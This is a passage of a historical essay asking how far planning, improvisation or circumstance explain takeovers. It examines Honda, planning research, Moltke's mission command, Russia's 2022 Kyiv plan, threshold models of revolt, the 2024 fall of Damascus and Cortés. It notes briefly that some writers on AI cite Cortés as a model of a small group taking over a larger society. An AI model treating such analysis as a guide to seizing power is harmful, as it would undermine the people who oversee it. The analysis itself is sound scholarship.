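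The evidence also makes Honda's move into larger motorcycles look less planned. Sales in America faltered in 1966 and fell in each of the next two years. Fujisawa cut short a trip to Germany, flew to the United States and decided that the existing models had become unattractive. He pressed Honda's engineers for new ones, and in 1969 the company released a powerful 750cc model. So poor American sales at least partly prompted a move that the consultants had presented as part of a consistent philosophy.

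The low costs owed more to foresight. In 1960 Honda opened a factory at Suzuka that could mass-produce the Super Cub cheaply, and Fujisawa had built it with international growth in mind. It gave Honda the capacity to sell huge numbers of small motorcycles abroad before anyone knew that Americans would buy them. Honda was also already one of Japan's leading motorcycle manufacturers, so it could survive a recall that might have ruined a smaller firm. Pascale's account is probably right about how the team found its product, but it leaves out much of what allowed the team to profit from the discovery.

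### Do planners do better on average?

One company's experience can't show whether planning generally helps. *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research* describes the results of individual studies as mixed and inconsistent. Researchers have therefore turned to meta-analysis, which pools many studies to estimate the average relationship between planning and performance.

Boyd's *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991) combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organisations. Boyd found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance, but warned of extensive measurement problems. Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa's *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?* (2010) pooled 46 studies of about 11,000 small firms. Planning helped these firms too, but helped new firms less than established ones, presumably because new firms have less information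 to plan with. Brinckmann and colleagues recommend planning and learning at the same time.

*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) used 87 correlations from 31 studies of public and private organisations and found a moderate positive relationship between planning and performance. Social scientists often call a correlation of about 0.3 moderate, and at that strength differences in planning would account statistically for about 9 per cent of the differences in performance. The relationship was strongest where researchers measured formal planning, and where they judged performance by whether organisations achieved their goals. Organisations that plan could be expected to do well by that standard, because they have usually written down some goals they think they can reach.

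The largest of these meta-analyses, Hamann, Halw and Guenther's *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2022), covers 183 independent samples, 84 of them new to such analyses, and corrects for measurement error. Their university's summary, *Does corporate planning pay off?* (TU Dresden, 2023), reports a definite correlation between planning and performance that has stayed stable over time and across types of planning. It also reports that manufacturers benefit more than other firms.

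These results make it hard to argue that planning is useless, but they don't show that it causes the better performance. Prosperous firms can more easily afford to plan, and firms that failed early are less likely to have answered a questionnaire.

The measures also reveal little about depth of planning. Researchers typically record whether a firm has a written plan, or how formal and thorough its planning process is. A firm that writes a plan in January and replaces it in June still counts as a planner, even if it improvised every decisive step. Mintzberg could therefore accept the correlations and keep most of his argument. In *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, he says that planning is really "strategic programming", which works out the consequences of strategies that a leader's vision or people's learning has already produced. Firms might well benefit from that even if planning never gave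 them a strategy.

### When a failed trial is the last

Honda's team could recover from their mistakes and learn from them. The recall of 1960 cost money, but Kawashima still had another product to sell, whereas a plotter who approaches the wrong officer may be arrested and never get another chance. Firms also make many decisions, so good ones can offset bad ones. A correlation across hundreds of firms is weak evidence about someone who has to risk everything on a single night.

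Some people who fail to seize power get another try. The Portuguese officers had one in April 1974 because most of their movement had stayed in barracks in March. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in February 1992 and spent two years in prison before a new president released him. He then turned to elections and won the presidency in 1998. Conquerors who arrive by sea may be more likely than either to get another try, if they can get back to their ships, as Albuquerque did after losing Goa.

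The emergent view therefore probably applies better to conquest by sea than to coups. Ansoff's reply to Mintzberg is strongest for coups, because events can move faster than anyone can learn from them. But plotters can't safely test their plans either. They can study what happened to earlier plotters, which is one reason to expect them to rely on templates.

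## Why military doctrine expects plans to fail

Armies can plan far more thoroughly than conspirators, yet many teach their officers to expect the plan to fail. Officers usually trace this lesson to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, and credit him with saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy.

Moltke's claim was narrower than the popular version, which makes planning sound almost pointless. In his 1871 essay "On Strategy", quoted in English by the quotations site WIST, he says that a plan cannot reach with any certainty past the first clash with the enemy's main force. He reasoned that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can see past it, and commanders then have to make new decisions based on the result. He thought a staff could settle a good deal before the first big battle, above all how to mobilise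 the troops and bring them together.

*Moltke (the Elder) on Strategy* (2008), from the think tank CNAS, quotes a translation in which Moltke also calls strategy "a system of ad hoc expedients". He meant that a commander must start with an idea and keep developing it as circumstances change, which is much closer to replanning than to having no plan.

### Railways and a battle, 1866

Moltke had studied railways long before he commanded large armies. According to WEHD's *Count Helmuth von Moltke*, he was one of the first directors of the Hamburg–Berlin line and published an article on railways in 1843. Before Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866, he worked out how many men each side could deliver by a given day. In his *Memorandum on the Possible War between Prussia and Austria*, he calculated that four Prussian corps, more than 100,000 men, could reach Dresden, the capital of Saxony, on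 the 31st day. The Austrians had only one railway line for bringing up troops from Hungary and other distant provinces. They could assemble at most 100,000 of these troops in time, and more than 150,000 other Prussians would oppose them.

Parts of this calculation went wrong before any major battle. The Prussian king hesitated to mobilise, and Austria started first. Moltke made up time by using five railway lines at once, but they ended in different places, so his troops arrived spread along a front of several hundred kilometres. He had also assumed that Austria would have to help defend Saxony. Instead, the Saxon army gave up Dresden and joined the Austrians in Bohemia. Moltke sent his three armies into Bohemia separately and intended them to converge at a place that depended on where the Austrians were.

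On the evening of 2 July, scouts found the Austrians near Königgrätz, closer than Moltke had supposed. Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded the nearest Prussian army, decided to attack in the morning. Moltke heard of this late that night and ordered the crown prince's army to march against the Austrian right flank. Friedrich Karl's men fought all morning with little success. The crown prince's troops began to arrive around midday and found the flank weakly held, because two Austrian corps had left their positions against orders to fight for a wood. Austria lost the battle and accepted an armistice within weeks.

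Moltke planned the transport in detail well ahead, but a subordinate chose the day of the battle, and Moltke settled the place and time of the decisive flank attack only about twelve hours beforehand.

### How mission command works

Moltke could leave so much open only if his subordinates could act without him. He believed that a commander who kept intervening would take over other people's work and have more than he could do. The German army wrote this approach into its regulations in 1888. It is now called "mission command", and the UK Ministry of Defence (2022) describes it as one of three tenets of British doctrine. The ministry's *bite-size doctrine* explains that NATO's latest general doctrine also keeps it.

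The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) sets out the method in detail. It begins with the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. Commanders write it themselves. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, so it should probably be no longer than a brief paragraph.

The orders that follow give each subordinate a task and the reason for it, but leave the method open. The manual's example is an April 1864 letter from Ulysses S. Grant, the Union's commanding general in the American Civil War, to William T. Sherman. Grant wanted Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, get as far as he could into enemy territory and damage its resources for war. He left Sherman free to choose how, but asked to see his plan. Sherman sent one six days later. He understood the purpose well enough to add that he would keep Johnston too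 busy to send troops against Grant.

Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, and then the Army requires them to act on their own initiative. They should tell their commander first if there is time, and otherwise act and report afterwards. They must consider whether the action serves their commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. This is similar to Bratman and colleagues' filter override, except that officers also know from the intent what the new plan must achieve.

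Mission command depends on competence and trust, which take years to build. Commanders are supposed to let subordinates make honest mistakes in training, where mistakes do less harm, so that each side learns what to expect of the other. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, an army has to do this before it can use mission command fully. Commanders also vary how much freedom they give. The US manual recommends closer control for river crossings and air assaults, where many units have to act together, than for a pursuit.

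This was still the current American statement in December 2025, when *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a US Army War College article, quoted its definition. The Army had updated its operations manual that March, according to the US Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026). British planners want larger changes to the system around mission command. *Developing Command and Control* (2025), a UK Ministry of Defence concept paper, says the existing arrangements are inadequate and that their processes and hierarchies do not adapt. It recommends developing people who can also work together without a hierarchy when necessary.

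### When initiative goes wrong

An officer who is free to depart from a plan can also wreck it. In early September 1914 the German armies were approaching Paris. Their supreme command, under Moltke's nephew of the same name, wanted to drive the French south-east, away from the city. It ordered General Alexander von Kluck's First Army to follow the Second Army and protect the flank. But Kluck was already well ahead of the Second Army and thought only his troops could catch the French. To drive them away from Paris, as the order intended, he disregarded the instruction to stay behind, crossed the Marne and left one weak corps to face the city.

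On 5 September a French army advancing from the direction of Paris ran into that corps. Kluck turned his other troops back to meet the attack, which opened a gap of about 40 kilometres between his army and the Second. British and French forces moved into the gap, and on 9 September the Germans began to retreat. Kluck was only partly responsible, since weeks of marching had exhausted his men and the supreme command had sent two corps to East Prussia. Still, his decision is awkward for believers in mission command, because he could argue that he was serving the supreme command's intent.

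Doctrine writers answer that initiative has limits. The Australian Army Research Centre quotes a line from Australian doctrine that mission command is not "some kind of laissez faire anarchy". By the US Army's test, Kluck should have weighed the benefit of pressing on against the risk of separating the armies, although a general at one end of the line is badly placed to judge a risk to the whole.

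A better reply is that headquarters, far away in Luxembourg, never gave Kluck the shared understanding that mission command depends on. That may be true, but this understanding is hardest to maintain when communications are poor, which is also when armies most need subordinates to act alone.

Other armies have adopted the language of mission command without much of the practice. The Israeli scholar Eitan Shamir compared the American, British and Israeli armies in *Transforming Command* (2011) and found that they had adopted it with mixed success. Each army interpreted the idea through its own culture. New technology and long periods of low-intensity conflict also affected how far commanders practised it.

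Some senior officers agree that there is a gap. Before the 2019 revision, General Stephen Townsend said that many American soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. Army leaders also thought mandatory training had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead. Researchers who studied Swedish company commanders in 2020 found little tolerance for failure, according to doc.surf's *Mission command*. An officer who expects one honest mistake to damage his career will probably ask for permission before acting.

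### Kyiv, February 2022

Russia tried to take Kyiv in 2022 by following a detailed, secret plan for seizing the state. Zabrodskyi, Watling and two colleagues give the fullest reconstruction in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a report from the Royal United Services Institute in London. They drew on captured Russian orders and data from Ukraine's general staff. They ask readers to treat the report as testimony, not as an academic study, because two of the four took part in Ukrainian decision-making during the war and much of their evidence remains secret.

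In July 2021 Russia's security service, the FSB, enlarged one of its sections into a directorate to plan the occupation of Ukraine. Russia planned to complete the invasion in ten days. Missiles and aircraft would strike air defences and command posts while special services killed or captured Ukraine's leaders. Special forces and airborne troops would seize airfields, power stations, the central bank and parliament, and columns of ground troops would close in on Kyiv from both sides of the Dnipro river. According to a 1st Guards Tank Army timetable found near Kyiv the following March, the army's troops would be clearing scattered resistance by the tenth day.

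The FSB and other special services would then set up occupation administrations. Russian officials had drawn up lists that sorted Ukrainians into four groups, ranging from people they planned to kill to people ready to collaborate. Pro-Russian members of parliament would form a "Movement for Peace" and ban resistance, and Russia could cut off electricity, water and money to areas that resisted. Russia planned to be ready to annex the country by August. Its leaders may have meant to secure Kyiv in two days. The Changing Character of War Centre's *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) infers this from an article that the Russian news agency RIA Novosti published by accident.

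The planners made four main assumptions:

- A quick victory would make the response of other countries irrelevant.
- Once Ukraine's leaders were gone, pro-Russian Ukrainians would speak up for the occupation.
- Control of heating, electricity and money would keep the apathetic majority quiet.
- The Russian army could beat the Ukrainian army in battle.

Russian secrecy worked very well at first. Ukrainian intelligence listened to the Russian units north of Kyiv and found that the men did not believe they were going to war. This helped persuade Ukraine's commanders that the real attack would come in Donbas, in the east, where they kept about half their manoeuvre forces. North of Kyiv, the Russians outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one.

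The Russian soldiers who invaded Ukraine in 2022 did not expect a war because nobody had told them about it. Even some deputy heads of branches in the general staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand. Most units received their orders within the last 24 hours and set off short of ammunition, fuel, food and maps. Secrecy caused similar problems for Kim Yong-hyun, South Korea's defence minister, when martial law was declared in Seoul in 2024.

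The plan began to fail on the first day at Hostomel, an airfield just outside Kyiv. Helicopters landed airborne troops there in two waves, but Ukrainian artillery shelled them and a mechanised counterattack drove them off the airfield. Inside the city, Ukraine's security service hunted down the groups targeting the country's leaders. Russian columns crowded onto the same roads and blocked the junctions. Some soldiers reached towns with unloaded weapons and asked residents where they were, and word of their position then reached Ukrainian gunners.

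By 27 February Russian commanders could see that the plan had gone badly wrong, but it included no fallback. It also set no points at which to check whether it was working. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had asked what would happen if a key assumption was false. A careful reader could have noticed these omissions before the invasion, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight.

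Officers on the ground might have improvised, but their orders gave them little more than a destination and a deadline, and they did not know how their tasks fitted into the whole operation. Many units had not had time to exchange encryption keys for their radios, and senior commanders often did not know where their troops were. In a typical battalion group, about half the men had barely met their commanders before the group formed. Near Mykolaiv, in the south, units kept following the order to bypass resistance, spreading themselves out around the city while its defenders gathered more troops.

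Other parts of the Russian armed forces did adapt, which supports this explanation. The air force, flying from bases inside Russia and away from the confusion on the ground, began changing its tactics on 27 February. At Mariupol, Russian troops expected a hard fight and knew they had to take the city. They lost many men at first, but soon formed new assault groups that worked better. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think that officers near Kyiv had too little information to use their initiative, not that Russian officers were incapable of it. Senior officers had to go forward to find out what was happening, and by early April the army had withdrawn from around Kyiv.

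Poor communication was only one reason for the failure. CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* also blames serious logistical problems and low combat readiness, and the Ukrainians fought much harder than Moscow had expected. But in the south, Melitopol and Kherson fell with little fighting, roughly as the planners had intended. Zabrodskyi and colleagues even think the whole plan could have succeeded if the Russians had carried it out competently. A long plan without alternatives can work where enough of its assumptions are true, as they were in parts of Ukraine.

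### Deep preparation, short plans

Ukraine had also planned for the wrong attack. Its general staff ordered units to move towards the northern front only about seven hours before the invasion, and many were not in position when it began. But Ukraine had been preparing for eight years. Its soldiers had fought in Donbas since 2014, and junior officers there had spent months studying the Russian positions opposite and working out how to defeat them. The army had formed five new artillery brigades. Many soldiers had left because of low pay, which was a problem in peacetime but gave the country a large pool of trained people to call up.

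Ukrainian commanders used these resources in ways they had not planned. Within a week they had formed new battalions from reservists and from military academy cadets and teachers. They raised the water level of the small Irpin river, making it a serious obstacle on the way to Kyiv. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, fire from two artillery brigades did much to stop the advance.

A force can therefore prepare thoroughly while planning only a short way ahead. The steps of a plan often depend on one another, so a single false assumption may make all the later steps useless. Guns and trained junior officers, however, are useful in many different battles, including ones nobody has foreseen. Moltke's railway timetables fixed a great deal in advance, but they too put his armies where they could fight any of several possible battles. The rebels who took Damascus in December 2024 may be another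 example, since they had spent years building their forces before an offensive that went much further than most people expected. Soldiers who improvise with a clear understanding of the intent can produce an emergent strategy, in Mintzberg's sense, while still pursuing the aim.

Conspirators will find it harder than armies do to prepare this way, because a private group that trained openly for years would probably attract the police. Officers planning a coup have an advantage over such groups, since the state has already trained their soldiers and given them weapons and radios. Many of the Portuguese officers who rebelled in 1974 had commanded men in the African wars, which may help explain how they coped with events that Carvalho's order did not cover.

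## The view that circumstances decide

Some writers think most successful seizures of power happen when a regime is already failing, and that whoever is in a position to take over gets the credit. Portugal in 1974 fits this view. After thirteen years of war in Africa, few of the government's own troops were still willing to defend it, and soldiers refused to fire on Captain Maia's column. Neither planning nor improvisation explains that refusal. These writers could also cite the smallpox that struck Mexico during the Spanish conquest, or the war of succession that split the Inca empire shortly before Pizarro's conquest.

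### Revolutions that nobody made

The American sociologist Theda Skocpol gave the most influential version of this argument in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which compares the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution* (2014) reports that she defined a social revolution as a rapid, basic transformation of a society's state and class structures, carried out partly by revolts from below. Most coups don't fit this definition. She wanted to explain social revolutions without starting from anyone's intentions, and *“States and Social Revolutions” by Theda Skocpol* (2020) quotes her call for a "nonvoluntarist, structural perspective".

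In Skocpol's account, an old monarchy falls behind stronger foreign rivals and needs more money and a better army to keep up. Either landowners with power in the government block the necessary reforms, or the strain of war breaks the army. The state can then no longer keep order in the countryside, and peasants who have resented their landlords for generations rise up because nobody can stop them. Revolutionary parties matter mostly afterwards, when they build a new centralised state. This was one of the features that led Skocpol to group the three revolutions together, according to The New York Review of Books. If she is right, the revolutionaries' plans do not explain why the old state fell.

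Critics object that this leaves leaders almost nothing to do. Friedrich Engels had accepted a similar conclusion, writing that without Napoleon, someone else would have taken his place. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gives two reasons for doubting this. Nobody knows what produces a great leader, so one may not appear when needed. A gifted leader might also join the government and save it. In *Happy anniversary?*, a review written forty years after Skocpol's book, Lawson argues that she separates structure from agency too sharply to capture how revolutionaries act. The Iranian revolution of 1979 also challenged her view, and in 1982 she conceded that its makers had brought it about deliberately.

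These objections don't apply to a weaker version of her argument, which holds that leaders make real choices but that those choices succeed only when the state is breaking down. This version is quite plausible, but we can't use it to predict when a weak state will fall or who will replace it. In Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran says that the usual structural causes of revolution are also present in many countries that never have one.

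### One person in a hundred

A small difference between two crowds can decide whether discontent turns into revolt. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

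Granovetter then replaces the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2. The first person still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold for joining is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent. About 6 people in 100 end up joining if the standard deviation is just under 12.2 percentage points, but nearly everyone does if it is just over 12.2.

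Average discontent is therefore a poor guide to what will happen. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models Revised*, point out that a group can be eager to act together and still do nothing because nobody will go first. Someone planning a revolution would need to know very precisely how thresholds are distributed. Much the same is true of a coup if it is a coordination game among officers, though plotters may know many of the officers personally.

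Granovetter's simple model doesn't allow anyone to drop out of a crowd, but a real government can arrest the first few people and frighten the rest.

### Why nobody could have named the date

Kuran, an economist, adds that people in a dictatorship hide their thresholds because showing how much they want change is dangerous. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of lying about what they believe. As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes safer. The people who most dislike the government tend to switch first, which makes switching safer for the next group. Because of this lying, which Kuran calls "preference falsification", a government can look secure to both its friends and its enemies until shortly before it falls.

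His best evidence is how badly revolutionaries predicted their own revolutions. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see the revolution in Russia, and the tsar fell within two months. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately told associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. That December, a month before the Shah left Iran, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

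Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to the fall of communism in eastern Europe in 1989. In Leipzig, some 70,000 people marched on 9 October without the security forces shooting, and larger crowds marched on the following Mondays. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Early in 1990, a polling institute asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year before. 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise, and 5 per cent said they had expected it. Kuran predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people. If he is right, even lifelong revolutionaries cannot plan for the date of one.

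Hidden preferences are hard to measure, however, and most of the evidence for them comes from after the event, when, as Kuran himself notes, people have good reasons to exaggerate how early they turned against the old government. The evidence that people were surprised is much stronger than the evidence for his explanation of why.

### Damascus, 27 November to 8 December 2024

Syrian rebels had been preparing for more than four years when they took Damascus, but the government fell much faster than they expected. This makes the case a useful test of how much preparation contributed. Kuran had excluded long civil wars because the two sides usually reveal their strength gradually. But the front in north-western Syria had hardly moved since March 2020, when Russia and Turkey agreed a ceasefire. By then, an offensive by President Bashar al-Assad's army and its allies had displaced over a million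 people and confined the rebels to a small area around Idlib. The strongest rebel group was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist organisation with past links to al-Qaeda, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, then known as Abu Mohammed al-Jolani.

The rebels prepared a great deal, as Ahmed al-Dalati, deputy commander of an allied group, describes in Al Majalla's *Syrian military leader*. They set up a joint operations room and a military academy that trained over 500 officers. They built rockets and drones in local workshops, although they lost nearly half the smuggled drone parts on the way. They also ran ministries in Idlib, partly to give people practice at governing.

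It is less clear when the rebels decided to take Damascus. Al Majalla dates the decision to April 2020, but al-Dalati describes an agreement to replace separate factions with unified institutions. That was preparation, but it would also have helped them defend Idlib. Better evidence of the aim is a statement al-Sharaa made before the victory. In May 2021, according to War on the Rocks, he told visiting tribal leaders that each institution the rebels built was "a step toward Damascus".

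New Lines Magazine's *Inside the Battle for Aleppo* reports that by early 2023 the rebels had decided that a large operation should aim to take Aleppo and the areas they had lost in the last campaign. Murhaf Abu Qasra, who led the HTS military wing, has given two accounts of what followed. Shortly after the victory, under his wartime name Abu Hassan al-Hamwi, he told The Guardian that planning for the operation to oust Assad had begun a year earlier. Rebels in the north and south had formed a joint war room that ultimately aimed to surround Damascus. *Hayat Tahrir Al Sham commander reveals years of planning behind rapid overthrow* (Maucourant Atallah, 2024) presented the same interview as evidence that the campaign had been planned for years.

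He is more modest in his later account, in Al Majalla's *Murhaf Abu Qasra on building a new army and Syria's future*. He says the idea arose a year ahead, the leaders decided three or four months ahead, and the initial focus was Aleppo. Both accounts can be true, since commanders may discuss an ultimate goal without expecting the next operation to reach it. I trust the later account more on the route, because a victorious general has little reason to understate his foresight.

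The rebels' public aims were even more modest. They called the operation "Deterrence of Aggression". Two days before Damascus fell, Hanci (2024) noted in *Syria at a Crossroads* that its stated purpose was to stop the government and Russia from escalating their bombardment of the north. The operation began at dawn on 27 November, about a week late because tanks and other equipment needed repairs.

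The opening went largely as planned. According to New Lines Magazine, whose account is openly sympathetic to the rebels, a team had slipped behind the front two days earlier and attacked the defenders from the rear. Four others, disguised as a militia commander's escort, got into a meeting in Aleppo and killed senior officers. The rebels had expected the battle to last nearly a year, but they decided it in two days. They had planned to encircle Aleppo but drove straight in instead.

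Abu Qasra says the fall of Aleppo within three days convinced the rebels that the government would collapse. People inside the government began asking them for amnesty. The rebels took Hama on 5 December after three days of heavier fighting, and al-Sharaa then told CNN that the goal was to overthrow the regime, according to The New Arab's *HTS leader Jolani says goal is to overthrow Assad regime* (2024). The main force did not stay long in Homs. Just Security recounts that smaller groups in the south mobilised and quickly reached the outskirts of Damascus. Assad fled on 8 December. On the road into Damascus, Abu Qasra passed his former enemies leaving on buses and water tankers.

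The rebels had therefore long aimed to remove Assad, but after Aleppo they revised their view of how far this operation could go. They had planned the breakthrough months ahead but seem to have chosen much of the route south within days.

### An army that was already giving way

On paper, the Syrian army greatly outnumbered the rebels. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* says its complete collapse surprised even opposition leaders. Inflation had cut soldiers' pay to barely $20 a month, according to New Lines Magazine's *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army*. One conscript near Idlib served at an outpost with three soldiers instead of nine because others had bribed their officers to let them leave, Citizen Digital's *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* reports. When the attack came, commanders told units to make their own plan or fall back to Homs, two Syrian security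 sources said in a Reuters report carried by Firstpost.

The army had also lost much of the foreign help that had kept it going, through events the rebels had not caused. Iranian advisers and allied militias had run its operational command, and many of the advisers left after Israeli air strikes in the spring of 2024, according to Iran International. One of those strikes killed General Mohammed Zahedi at the Iranian consulate in Damascus on 1 April (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Israel then badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad, while Russia was busy in Ukraine.

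The Syria researcher Belhadj Klaz concludes that the regime collapsed and that nobody really toppled it. Research published since mostly supports him on the causes. Niakooee and Mousavi Kordmiri (2025), in *The reasons behind the different outcomes of power struggle in Syria*, ask why the government survived the earlier civil war but fell in 2024. They point to the erosion of the army, falling support even among minorities, and a regional balance that had turned against Assad. *How Syria's Dynasty Collapsed* (2025) similarly blames corruption and weakened allies. The regime's last days also looked rather like one of Granovetter's cascades, since the Middle East Institute reports that people across the country rose up as the rebels advanced.

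### Could anyone have walked in?

People who believe in preparation can accept nearly all of this and still reply that an opening is useless to someone who isn't ready for it. Abu Qasra makes this point himself when he says that another year would have made his forces stronger, but the opportunity would probably have shrunk. The rebels could not have trained 500 officers in the few weeks between the blows to Hezbollah and the attack. Turkish-backed factions in the north faced the same weak army, and Turkey controlled much of the rebels' weaponry, yet HTS led the offensive.

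Preparation may also have sped up the collapse. By midnight on the first day, reports of widespread collapse were reaching the army's operations room in Aleppo, according to Middle East Eye. Attacks from behind the lines probably contributed. The rebels had police, hospital staff and service crews ready for Aleppo, and told residents to stay at home. If their orderly behaviour in Aleppo made surrender seem safer elsewhere, it lowered other people's thresholds. Leaders have a similar role in Kuran's account. They can't know exactly how discontent is distributed, but they can sense that there is a lot of it and make the government look beatable.

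The reply is convincing about who took power, and less so about whether Assad would have lasted. The southern groups also reached the edge of Damascus quickly, though only after the fall of Aleppo and Hama had made it clear that the army would not hold. Feinstein International Center's *Kimberly Howe addresses fall of Assad regime in Syria* compares Assad's government with the Afghan republic, which also depended on foreign support and collapsed in 2021 within days of losing its main cities. The Taliban had prepared for years too, so that case doesn't show whether preparation or circumstances mattered more.

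Syrian army records from the first two days could help show whether preparation or circumstances mattered more, because news of Aleppo's fall had not yet spread. Preparation deserves more of the credit if units broke mainly where the rebels had infiltrated or used their new drones, but circumstances deserve more if units on quiet parts of the front were deserting at the same rate. Rebel orders written before 27 November would show whether anyone had assigned forces to Hama, Homs and Damascus, and whether the police and service crews were meant for Aleppo alone.

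One country's history isn't enough to show how often weak governments survive because nobody is ready to replace them. Researchers would have to rate the strength of many governments in advance, using signs such as soldiers' real pay, the share of posts filled and dependence on foreign troops, and then compare those that faced a well-prepared opponent with those that did not. Otherwise, any government that falls can be called weak afterwards. One of these signs was present in Syria in 2023, when soldiers' pay was already almost worthless and Arab governments were welcoming Assad back into the Arab League.

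## Did Cortés have a plan for Mexico?

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with roughly 500 Spaniards. In August 1521 he took Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Mexica, or Aztecs, who ruled much of central Mexico. People, including some who write about AI, often cite him to show that a small group can take over a much larger society. His reputation as a strategist rests largely on his own letters to the king, yet by his own account he chose many of the decisive steps late. The main exception is the final siege, which he planned months ahead, after his first attempt to control the city ended in a rout.

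### Breaking with the governor

Cortés was a minor nobleman who had spent about fifteen years on Hispaniola and Cuba, partly as secretary to Cuba's governor, Diego Velázquez. In October 1518 Velázquez gave him written instructions for a voyage along the Mexican coast. Cortés could explore, trade and look for an earlier expedition, but he could not found a settlement. Velázquez wanted to conquer and settle the new lands himself and was waiting for the crown's permission.

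Elliott (1986), in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V*, makes a good case that Cortés already had other ideas. Cortés got a clause into his instructions that let him do whatever best served God and the crown in an emergency, and he hurried away before Velázquez's permission could arrive. But he can hardly have planned to conquer the Mexica at this stage. Elliott thinks Cortés settled on that aim at Easter 1519, when he learned at a meeting on the coast that a powerful ruler, Moctezuma, lived somewhere inland.

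Cortés then needed a legal excuse for staying. He pretended to agree with Velázquez's supporters that the expedition should go home, and the other soldiers, who wanted gold and land, demanded to continue. Under Castilian law, the good men of a community could set laws aside if they all demanded it. The soldiers therefore declared themselves a town, Veracruz, and appointed a council, which made Cortés its chief magistrate and captain. He now claimed to answer only to the king. On 1 July a ship brought news that the king had already given Velázquez the right to conquer and settle. Cortés pretended not to know, and sent two representatives to Spain with the town's case and all the gold he had.

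This was careful work, and Cortés followed the same legal strategy until the king named him governor in October 1522. Grounding his ships was more of a reaction. Some of Velázquez's supporters had plotted to seize a vessel and warn him, and Cortés had two of them executed. In *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, Cortés explains that he feared more of his men would leave once they saw how many people lived in the country. He therefore ran the ships aground on the pretext that they were unseaworthy, which also let him use the sailors as soldiers.

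### The road inland

The people of Cempoala, a town near Veracruz, resented paying tribute to Moctezuma and asked Cortés for protection. They also chose much of his route. When he marched inland in August 1519, lords loyal to Moctezuma offered to guide him around Tlaxcala, an independent state that had been fighting the Mexica for generations. The Cempoalans warned him that this was a trap and told him the Tlaxcalans would be his friends. He took their advice because he trusted them more than the lords.

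The Tlaxcalans attacked Cortés. They killed two of his horses in the first skirmish and fought several battles over the following weeks, while he burned their villages. He overheard his men calling him a madman and saying they should go back to the sea without him. Then the Tlaxcalan leaders offered peace. Cortés had hoped for an alliance with them but had not expected to fight them first.

Moctezuma's envoys were in Cortés's camp at the time, and they and the Tlaxcalans each warned him not to trust the other. Cortés writes that he was "not a little pleased on seeing their want of harmony" and that he privately thanked both. He had already used the Cempoalans' grievances against Moctezuma, but he seems to have learned how deep the divisions went only when he encountered them.

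Cortés next went to Cholula, against the Tlaxcalans' advice, partly to avoid looking weak. A woman there told his enslaved interpreter, now usually known as Malintzin, that the townspeople and Moctezuma's troops were about to attack. Cortés locked up the town's leaders and ordered an assault, which by his count killed more than 3,000 people in two hours. Historians still dispute whether there was a plot. The Tlaxcalans, who had also warned him of one, had a reason to want Cholula punished, because it had recently left their side for Moctezuma's.

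Cortés found his road to the capital partly because he was curious about a volcano. He sent ten men to learn why it smoked. They could not reach the top, but they came across a better road than the one Moctezuma's envoys had recommended, and Cortés took it. On 8 November Moctezuma received him in Tenochtitlan and lodged the Spaniards in a palace.

### Holding the city and losing it

In his second letter to the king, Cortés says he had promised in an earlier one to make Moctezuma a captive, a corpse or a subject of the crown. Such a promise would be good evidence of a plan, but nobody has found the earlier letter, and Elliott thinks Cortés may never have written it. Later in the second letter, Cortés says he decided to take Moctezuma prisoner after six days in the city, when he had seen how easily the Mexica could destroy him. His pretext was the killing of some Spaniards near the coast, which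 he had heard about at Cholula. Spaniards in the Caribbean had often seized local rulers, so he probably had a precedent for this even if he decided on it late.

The Spaniards spent 235 days in Tenochtitlan before open war, and it is unsettled whether they seized Moctezuma near the beginning or near the end of that time (Letras Libres, 2019). If it was near the end, Cortés was a guest for months, though he later claimed to have been in control.

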